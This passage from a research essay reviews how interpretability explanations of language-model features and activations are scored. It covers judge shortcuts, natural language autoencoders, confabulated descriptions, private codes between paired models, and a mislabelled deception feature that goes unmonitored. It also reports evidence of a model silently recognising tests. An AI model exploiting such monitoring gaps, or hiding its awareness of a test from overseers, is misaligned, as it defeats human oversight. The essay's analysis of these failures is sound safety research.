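It is 0 for a perfect prediction. Predicting 60% when the truth is 80% gives an error of about 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for the smaller subject model and 0.08 for the larger. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation: the model's own stated reasons, contrasting examples in which the answer changed, and two methods that list the most influential words. With these explanations, the average errors were 0.09 to 0.10 for the smaller model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the larger, so no method reliably helped. In the best case, contrasting examples cut the error on questions about sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15 for the smaller model.

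A further experiment suggests that GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of something simple. Mills and colleagues replaced the subject model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague but true one and 0.16 with the formula's actual weights.

The comparison with predictions made without an explanation is the most useful part of this design. If a judge predicts 90% of a model's answers correctly with an explanation, but would have predicted 90% without it, its accuracy is not evidence that the explanation is good. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that this is still a problem, as several kinds of explanation improved predictions only slightly. The paper suggests this is because the judge mostly solves the task itself and assumes that the subject model did the same.

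One remedy is to hide the names of the possible answers, so that the judge sees "class A" and "class B" instead of, for example, "positive" and "negative". The judge then can't name the answer just by solving the task. But an explanation can score well just by revealing which class is which. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a baseline that did only this beat the other concept-based explanations, although it contained no information about the subject model.

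### A rule that never reads the label

Feature labels have a similar problem. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing test runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. Two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, did nearly all the runs. The judges' average balanced accuracy was 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token of the passage is marked, without using the label or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979.

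This was possible because of how the software built the examples. For a positive example, it cut out 17 tokens around the point where the feature was most active, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. It then marked the strongly active tokens, which nearly always included the ninth. A negative example had no active tokens, so the software picked positions to mark at random. But it restarted its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks landed in the same places in every negative example and almost never on the ninth token. Negative examples also had more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in positive examples. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

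The website had not stored which tokens the judges saw marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and inferred which version had run. If the marks on the negative examples had instead been placed at random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges. The result for counting doesn't depend on which version ran, because the number of marks can be calculated from the stored activations.

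Other test sets contained different clues to the right answers. In newer Neuronpedia runs on a larger model, the middle-token rule was nearly useless at 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981 against the judges' 0.794. OpenAI's 2023 release listed the five passages with the highest activations first for every neuron. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else got an average simulation score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had not seen the order of the passages, so it could not have used this clue.

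Chen also proves how well a rule that reads only the marks can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently the software marks positive and negative examples. It is 0 if the marks follow the same pattern in both and 1 if the patterns never overlap. A test with a TV of 0 would therefore limit every such rule to 0.5, but Chen has not yet built one.

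#### Does the judge read the label?

None of this shows that the judges used these shortcuts. To test whether they followed the middle-token rule, Chen looked for examples where the rule gives the wrong answer, but found only 16 for each of three judges. Each judge rejected all five negative examples with a mark in the middle and accepted nine or ten of the eleven positive examples without one. The judges therefore rarely followed the rule on these examples, though 16 are too few to settle much. They may still have used the number of marks, since they tended to score higher on features where counting marks also worked well.

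The shuffled-explanation control is a better test of whether a judge uses the label. In this control, each feature gets a label that belongs to another feature. If the score hardly changes, the judge was basing its predictions on something other than the label.

Chen ran this control on new 64-token passages, cut from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score over 49 features was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its predictions clearly depended on the labels. The best rule that always bet on the same position scored 0.015. Jev had scored higher on the website's own passages, at 0.478, but that score is weaker evidence because a rule that always bet on the middle token scored about 0.72 there.

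Weaker judges had mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 on the new passages with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so a small open model can judge explanations to some extent. Two models with fewer than half a billion parameters, which Chen tested on OpenAI's neurons, did no better with the right labels than with shuffled ones. A laboratory would have no reason to doubt the honesty of either model, but their verdicts would not help it tell right labels from wrong ones.

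Training a judge on such examples adds a further risk that it will learn shortcuts. Chen trained a very small model on the website's passages, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without any labels scored 0.438, so most of its apparent skill didn't come from the labels. On the new passages, the model trained with labels fell to 0.193. A laboratory that trains its own judge could easily produce one like this if it doesn't check for shortcuts.

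Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label and drops to that rule's level when the labels are shuffled. This seems right, and it takes little work.

Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on both sets of passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the giveaway changed the order. The study therefore doesn't show that published comparisons between features are wrong, but it used only one judge and one autoencoder. Other choices in building a test can matter more. Chen cites *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which found that the choice of text and examples moved scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, and changed which features scored highest.

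### Features with nothing to explain

Even a judge that reads every label carefully can approve labels for features that have no clear meaning. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps experts find where automated interpretation goes wrong. They sort features into five categories: features that are well explained, features whose label misses a pattern in the wording (such as a shared prefix), features whose label misses a pattern in the context (such as a topic), noisy features that are active on unrelated pieces of text, and features that result from the autoencoder splitting one concept in two at an arbitrary point.

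Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each worked for about two hours, and a simple classifier extended their verdicts to the features they hadn't looked at. All three concluded that about half of the features were well explained and that most of the rest were noisy. A better explainer would not help with the noisy features, because they have no pattern to describe.

Kim and colleagues then asked what would happen if people relied on the scores alone. On 233 features that at least one expert had examined, automatic thresholds passed 58% of the noisy ones as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87% of them. The comparison treats one researcher's judgement as the correct answer, and that researcher consulted Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own verdicts. The threshold was also lenient. It passed any feature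 with an average score above 0.35, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, so a stricter one might have caught more noisy features.

Arbitrary splits between features are harder for a judge to catch. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and the expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two features. Showing a judge one label at a time makes it safer, but it also prevents the judge from noticing such a split. Someone who searched the labels for "state" would find one feature and have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

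### What a pass certifies

If a label passes a well-built test, the laboratory learns that this judge could predict the feature's activity on these passages with the label but not without it. The test rules out labels that have nothing to do with the feature and gives the laboratory a number it can check. But a label that passes can still be wrong about why the feature is active.

Suppose one of the laboratory's 10,000 features is active whenever the subject model processes a statement that it represents as false. In the text used for the test, nearly all such statements are lies told by villains in novels. The explainer reads the active passages and writes the label "dialogue by fictional villains". The judge gets 50 passages with villains, where the feature was active, and 50 ordinary passages, where it wasn't. It sorts them all correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 1. With a shuffled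 label, it does no better than guessing. The label has passed every check so far, and an honest and careful judge would certify it.

The laboratory then labels the feature as related to fiction and sets no alarm for it. Months later, the subject model tells a user something that it represents as false. The feature is active even though the conversation contains no villain, and nobody is monitoring it. Bills and colleagues warned of this when they wrote that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they were "simply describing a correlation".

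The judge needed to see a villain telling the truth, or a false statement in a news report, because more passages of the same kind would not have separated villains from falsehood. Somebody had to think of testing those cases. Counterfactual simulation can produce them if the tester changes the right detail in a passage. But the explainer and the judge may both find the explanation about villains so obvious that neither looks for an alternative, particularly if they are copies of the same model.

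The laboratory could also test what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues propose an intervention test in which the experimenter alters the feature's activity while the subject model writes. The score measures how much more likely the judge thinks the label is after reading the altered text than after reading normal text. The comparison has to hold the strength of the change fixed, because a strong enough change makes almost any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe. If turning up the supposed villain feature made the model give false answers about train times, the label would score badly.

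This kind of test may suit a weaker judge better than simulation does. Paulo and colleagues point out that to predict when a feature will be active, the judge has to approximate the computation that activates it in the subject model, which becomes harder as the subject model becomes more capable. The feature's effect on the output may still be easy to recognise. However, this helps only with features that visibly affect what the model writes, and a feature that merely detects falsehoods might not.

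## What does it show when an activation can be rebuilt from its description?

In a simulation test, a judge uses a label to predict when one feature is active. A reconstruction test rebuilds a whole activation from its description alone and measures how close the result is to the original. Nobody has to read the description, so if a close match proved it true, a laboratory could certify millions of descriptions without a judge.

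### From activation to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built their method around this test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that begin as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer, which is the explainer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor checks the explanation by reading only those paragraphs and trying to rebuild the activation.

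Training makes the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from z. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, and its reward is higher the closer the reconstructor gets. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

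FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average activation, h̄, scores 0, and a perfect match scores 1.

This objective does not require readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the subject model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model reading them would be attending to. They trained both copies on those guesses first, and penalised the verbalizer for moving far from the style it had learned at this stage. Training on the guesses alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for the subject models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

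The descriptions were useful in practice. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model answered, and before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another trial, an AI agent had to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause without seeing the training data. The researchers had not reliably observed this with earlier tools.

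Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that human readers would not notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should have lowered the FVE sharply if the match depended on particular words or their order, but it fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. This is good evidence against a code made of odd spellings or word choices, but it doesn't rule out a code made of false statements, because the changes preserve what the statements mean.

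### A clause that finds the state and a clause that explains it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented the method to the public as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a close match between the original and rebuilt activations cannot support a reading that strong. The description has to identify the activation for the reconstructor, but it does not have to explain what the activation does.

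Their example is a description with two clauses. According to the first, the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". According to the second, it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may already give the reconstructor everything it needs. Suppose it does, and that the rebuilt activation has a squared error of 0.20 (an invented figure). Three versions of the description then score the same:

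| Second clause | Squared error | What should happen if someone switches the state off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | No prediction |
| The model is deciding to soften bad news | 0.20 | Bad news becomes blunter |
| The model is estimating the reader's social class | 0.20 | The model stops adjusting to the reader's class |

An experimenter who switched the state off could tell these versions apart, but the reconstruction test can't.

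In practice, the second clause will usually move the rebuilt activation a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the verbalizer is then credited for where the clause moves the activation, not for whether the clause is true. This matters most for claims about motive. "The model is softening bad news" and "the model is feigning regret so that the user won't complain" share most of their subject matter, so they may well lead to similar activations, but a laboratory worried about deception would want to know which one is true.

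Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of a description's claims affects the reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. They also tested only claims about the text the subject model was reading, not claims about what the model was doing with that text.

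The same gap affects their most striking result. They used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model's activations towards awareness of testing, and tended to become rarer when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that the results would look the same if that state represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark. Nobody has checked the further claim that the state is a belief that "I am being tested".

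A true statement can also earn nothing. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove this for activations of length 1. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is:

smallest error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But east and west cancel out, so μ is zero, and the smallest error is 2 with or without the description. Training a verbalizer on this reward therefore doesn't encourage it to include the description.

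### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The experiment used a publicly released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another model changed one claim in a description to a false alternative and left everything else alone. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both versions, and Dingeto compared the scores:

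drop = score(original description) − score(description with one claim changed)

The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. If it drops by more than a small threshold, the claim is grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive. In one control, where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time.

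Further tests suggest that the score depends mainly on the description's general subject. Paraphrasing the description lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation, since a simple probe recovered them only about a third as accurately as it recovered the general topic. The verbalizer wrote specific claims anyway, and the test did not penalise it for getting them wrong.

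*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic experiment on the same Qwen model, comparing two autoencoders. One was trained in the usual way, and the other started from initial guesses that Claude was asked to make false. After full training, the normal version reached an FVE of 0.70. The version started on falsehoods reached 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

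One possible explanation is that a few true details provide nearly all the information used to rebuild the activation. Even when told to make everything up, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose initial guesses covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that false claims vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of false claim indicates.

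Dingeto found that second pattern in small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation is known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the verbalizer wrote "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", and the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing "Mia", the only true detail of the three, lowered it by 0.01. The false words had become a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

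Dingeto exposed the codes by training a replacement reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With it, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts of the descriptions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. The result shows that codes can arise without anyone rewarding secrecy, and that a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer can't reveal them. The models were tiny and the stories formulaic, so this doesn't show that the Claude autoencoders use codes like these.

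### How much of a description is made up

A confabulation is a false claim in an explanation, stated as if it had been read off the model. Lek and colleagues measured something close to this in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the subject model had read. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. These claims made up more than half of the tokens in the descriptions.

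A second judge, which saw the same descriptions but not the original text, picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. It also answered questions about the text's topic, grammar and tone with 79% to 86% accuracy. A reader can therefore learn a good deal from a description even when most of its claims are unsupported.

Training for a closer match also didn't make the descriptions more accurate. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders and tracked an index that combined unsupported claims with defects in the writing. The index rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). Both changed as training progressed, so the correlations don't prove that a closer match causes confabulation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of plausible claims in the normal version fell from 21% to 7.6% during the same stage of training.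 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for the Claude models. The studies disagree about whether confabulation gets worse, but none found that better reconstruction eliminated it.

Larger subject models may have more accurate descriptions. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. Its autoencoder had an FVE of 0.61, lower than the small Qwen model's 0.70, so FVE is a poor guide to which descriptions to trust more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes, especially ones that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

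A description can be faithful to the subject model even when the text doesn't support it, because the model might be predicting a name that never appears. But many of the errors are plainly inventions. For a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then added two more wrong names.

Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward in a version called Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives a copy of the activation blurred by random noise and uses the description to remove the noise. "East or west" now helps, because it rules out north when the blurred copy lies between north and east. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, limited the growth of unsupported claims and produced fewer writing defects. The reward still depends on predicting the activation, so a false claim can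 still earn it if it helps the prediction.

### Training the subject model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to repair the verbalizer by rewarding it for grounded claims. Its reward increased, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had mostly rearranged its sentences in ways that raised the reward.

The remedy that worked was to train the subject model. Dingeto's method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to one of the subject model's layers during training. Each predictor has to recover a chosen fact from the activation, such as where a story takes place, and the subject model learns to keep those facts easy to read:

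total loss = language loss + w × predictor loss

The language loss measures how well the model predicts text, and w sets how much weight the predictors get. The predictors' targets come from the text itself, so there is no verbal description in which a code could develop.

In the artificial stories, new verbalizers trained on these subject models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The result was weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. For that model, 44% of the chosen words the verbalizer mentioned were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. A new probe recovered the same facts from the activations much more reliably than the verbalizer reported them. When Dingeto used such a probe to check the verbalizer's claims, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

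A laboratory could use this to make a judge's work easier, but only for facts chosen in advance. It would also have to keep up this training, because most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. Dingeto found that altering the activations barely changed what the model did, so RECAP can show that a model stores a fact but not that it uses it.

### Oracles and their confidence

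A natural language autoencoder produces whatever description helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation, while an activation oracle answers a question, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" Researchers train the oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. At run time, the software adds activations from the subject model to the oracle's own, and the oracle answers in words.

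Questions make an oracle convenient to use, but they also suggest answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewording could raise or lower the scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up account about memorable brand names. A verbalizer's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Is the model thinking about Russian?"

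A laboratory might try to handle such errors by accepting only confident answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this approach in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, comparing five measures of confidence on four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters. The subject models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and the oracle had to name the word from the activations. Each combination of method and oracle had 6,000 samples (20 words × 100 prompts for the subject model × 3 questions for the oracle).

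The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples. Asking them to state their confidence as a number gave no useful signal for any oracle. When the secret word was "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues got better results by asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the oracle gave its most common answer. This gave the correct answer a confidence of 75% and the wrong one 10%. If they knew all the possible words in advance, they could have the oracle score each one. This improved every oracle's accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods.

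Tuning the repeated-question method requires a few cases with known answers, and five secret words were enough here. But a laboratory looking for a hidden motive has no list of 20 candidates, and success on secret words may not carry over to motives. Repetition also can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time.

### A checker from outside the pair

The reconstructor is a poor certifier because it isn't independent of the verbalizer. Both start as copies of the subject model, are trained on the same guesses, and adapt to each other during training. Anything in the verbalizer's output that helps the reconstructor raises the score, including a private code. Using a separately trained reconstructor would help reveal some codes, but it would still test only whether the right activation can be rebuilt from the description.

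A separate trusted judge could check each claim against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when they used Haiku 4.5 to check claims about the text in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. They found Haiku generally reliable, though it made some mistakes. This is one of the few cases in which a weaker model has judged explanations of a stronger one.

The judge would have to be very accurate, though, because so many of the claims are unsupported. In the example of 10,000 labels, the judge passed 95% of sound labels and 15% of wrong ones. If it did equally well on 1,000 claims, of which 760 were unsupported (roughly the lowest rate that Lek and colleagues found in the released autoencoders), it would pass 228 supported claims and 114 unsupported ones. A third of the certified claims would be unsupported, whereas only 3.8% of the certified labels were wrong. Sending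 rejected descriptions back for another try might not help much. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

Checking claims against the text also can't settle the ones a laboratory most needs to certify, which are about what the subject model is doing. Šekrst and Geld propose testing these by intervention, with a technique that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tried on a poem. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the subject model's activations, and the couplet changed as intended about half the time.

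A judge could apply this to the clause about softening bad news by changing it to "deciding to deliver bad news bluntly" and writing down how the subject model's answers should change. If the edit didn't change the rebuilt activation, the judge would mark the clause as unverified. Otherwise, an experimenter would add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the subject model's activations, and the judge would compare the new answers with its prediction.

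People would first need evidence that the judge can change one claim without changing others. Dingeto found that one commercial model made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. An open model with 12 billion parameters made valid edits 99.3% of the time, so a judge may not need to be large to do this well.

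The judge must also interpret failed and partial effects correctly. The edit to the poem failed about half the time even though the model had apparently planned the rhyme, so a single failure would not prove a claim false. In *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), removing one feature that tracked a particular name in GPT-2 weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts after fifteen such features were removed. A judge would accept too many false claims if it treated any effect as confirmation, and would reject too many true ones if it required a complete change of behaviour. People could measure both kinds of error on subject models in which they had planted a motive.

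Finally, the laboratory would have to keep the judge's verdicts out of the verbalizer's training. If the verbalizer were rewarded for descriptions that the judge passed, it could learn to get descriptions past the judge without becoming more truthful, as Dingeto's verbalizer did when it was rewarded for grounded claims.

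## Is an explanation that is simple for the weaker model simple for people?

Two explanations of the same model can both seem to fit the evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations that both looked valid. Researchers often choose the simpler explanation in such cases. If a laboratory leaves this choice to a weaker model, the model will choose whichever explanation is simpler for itself, and the staff will have to work with that explanation.

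### Counting bits for a particular reader

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity and warn that they can rank explanations differently. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, however elaborate each one is. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to state the explanation. Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They write conciseness as a description length:

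DL(E) = |E|_B

E is the explanation, and B is the background theory, which is everything the reader already knows. B matters because "White castled" is a complete explanation for a chess player, while a beginner also needs the rule for castling.

A word that a reader expects with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information for that reader. A word with probability 1 in 1,024 therefore carries 10 bits, and one with probability 1 in 4,096 carries 12.

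Suppose one of the laboratory's features is active on the small print below items for sale on websites. The judge has seen so much of this text in training that it has a single word for it, which costs it 12 bits. Explanation A consists of that word. People have no such word, so they need six common ones, "small print under an online listing", at 10 bits each. Explanation B is "formal business English", which costs either reader three common words. With these invented figures, the description lengths are:

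| | Judge | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 12 bits | 60 bits |
| Explanation B | 30 bits | 30 bits |

If both explanations fit the test passages equally well, the judge prefers A and the person prefers B. Neither has made a mistake.

The disagreement matters less when one explanation fits much better. Under the principle of minimum description length, a reader adds the bits needed to correct an explanation's errors:

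total length = length of explanation + length of corrections

If B needed 40 bits of corrections and A needed none, B's total would be 70 bits for either reader, and the person would also prefer A, which totals 60 bits for them. A judge's simplicity ranking is therefore most likely to mislead people when the evidence hardly separates the candidates, which is also when people most need a tiebreaker.

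### The invariance theorem

A theorem from the 1960s limits how far two readers can disagree. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and applies to any two languages in which one can write every possible program. If the judge's language is J and the person's is P, there is a constant c such that, for every explanation E:

|K_J(E) − K_P(E)| ≤ c

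The proof uses a translator, written in P, that can run any program written in J. Putting the translator in front of a description in J turns it into a description in P, so K_P(E) is at most K_J(E) plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. c doesn't depend on E because the same translators work for every explanation.

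This makes the choice of reader matter little for very long explanations. If an explanation takes a million bits and the translator takes 10,000, the two lengths differ by at most about 1%. But a feature label takes only a few dozen bits, and the translator could easily be a thousand times longer.

The theorem guarantees that the two readers rank A and B the same way only if the judge sees a difference of more than 2c:

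K_P(A) ≤ K_J(A) + c < K_J(B) − c ≤ K_P(B)

If the description lengths in the table are the shortest possible, c must be at least 48, because the length of A differs by 48 bits between the readers. The guarantee would then need a difference of more than 96 bits, and the difference for the judge is only 18. A realistic c would be much larger. If the judge had 1,000 concepts that people lacked and each took 60 bits to define, the definitions alone would take 60,000 bits. No two labels differ in length by nearly that much, so the theorem holds for them but gives no practical assurance.

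Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that standard complexity measures model people poorly because they don't account for readers' limited time and memory. For example, a person may need years to work through a one-line program by hand.

People can, however, learn some of the translator. Suppose the staff learn a new word for the small print, which takes 60 bits to define once and 12 bits for each use. Then n labels take 60 + 12n bits instead of 60n. One label takes more bits with the new word (72 against 60), but two labels take fewer (84 against 120). Once the staff know the word, they also rank A and B as the judge does. How much the difference between readers matters in practice therefore depends on how many new concepts people must learn, how often those concepts recur and how hard they are to teach.

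### Does the best explanation depend on who is asking?

Gauderis and colleagues hold that the quality of an explanation depends on its interpreter's goals and abilities. The argument for this view starts from the link between understanding and compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the example of a pendulum, where an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of measurements. Someone with the equation understands the motion better than someone with only the table. But compression doesn't always help understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't make the contents easier to understand. An explanation has to compress in a way that helps somebody understand, and which compressions help depends on what that person already knows.

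Which explanation suits people also depends on what they want to do with it. The laboratory wants to know which features to monitor for deception, so it needs an explanation that is accurate on the rare passages where the subject model conceals something. A linguist studying the same feature may care only about ordinary text, so a label that is accurate enough for the linguist could be useless to the laboratory. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by letting the interpreter choose the data on which to measure an explanation's errors.

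The truth of an explanation depends less on the reader than its simplicity does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's own computations contain an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the model's actual ones, which doesn't depend on who reads it. A claim that a feature is active on small print doesn't become false because someone finds it long-winded, and a judge can check it on behalf of people who would have worded it differently.

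But researchers also treat simplicity as evidence of truth. *Evaluating Explanations* includes it among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. If the judge finds A simpler and the person finds B simpler, their rankings can't both be reliable guides to truth. The judge's ranking may be more reliable, because the judge probably learned from much the same text as the subject model and in much the same way, so its concepts may be closer to the ones the subject model uses. If so, the judge's ranking would be the better guide to what the subject model computes, even though the person's would be the better guide to what people can use. The laboratory should then accept A and use the 60 bits needed to spell it out.

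It should not accept A without having it spelled out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives predictions without explanations to an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons such as its track record. Interpretability researchers want to believe a claim because of the content of its explanation. If a laboratory acts on a certified explanation that its staff cannot follow, it is relying on the judge's track record instead of that content.

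### The hope that networks learn human concepts

The dispute would matter less if people could understand whatever networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they handle new cases by picking up real regularities instead of memorising examples. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A network that generalises has found some of the world's regularities through its training data. People have spent centuries finding and naming regularities in the same world, so their concepts should overlap with the network's.

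Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give reasons for doubt. Networks often solve problems in unintuitive ways, using concepts that are not obvious to people, and some of what they learn is memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, cannot succeed unless the principle is true. This explains why researchers in the field tend to assume the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, that people can understand most of the important behaviour, and make sure none of their formal results depends on it.

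Even the strong version would not guarantee that a judge's explanations are simple for people. It puts no limit on how long understanding may take, so a concept that takes a month to learn still counts as understandable. A laboratory with 9,500 unread labels needs to know how long people would take to understand them, as well as whether they could in principle.

### Separating an explanation's length from the cost of matching its concepts

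Gauderis and colleagues split the description length of an explanation in a way that isolates what depends on the reader:

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I)

Here M is the model broken down into parts, and I is the scheme for interpreting those parts. The representation term, L_rep, is the length needed to describe the parts and how they connect. It depends only on the model, so a computer can measure and reduce it. The interpretation term, L_int, is the length needed to match the parts to the reader's concepts, and it grows with the gap between those concepts and what the parts do. The sum of the two terms is an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation.

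Breaking the model down differently can reduce the representation cost but produce parts that are harder to interpret. By what Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion, the new breakdown is better only if the saving in representation is at least as large as the increase in interpretation. Their criterion has one human interpreter in mind, but applying it to two readers shows how a judge could go wrong. With invented numbers:

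| | Representation cost | Interpretation cost for judge | Interpretation cost for person | Total for judge | Total for person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old breakdown | 200 | 40 | 50 | 240 | 250 |
| New breakdown | 120 | 60 | 150 | 180 | 270 |

The new breakdown takes 80 fewer bits to represent. The judge needs 20 more bits to interpret it, for a net saving of 60, but the person needs 100 more, so the old breakdown was better for them by 20 bits.

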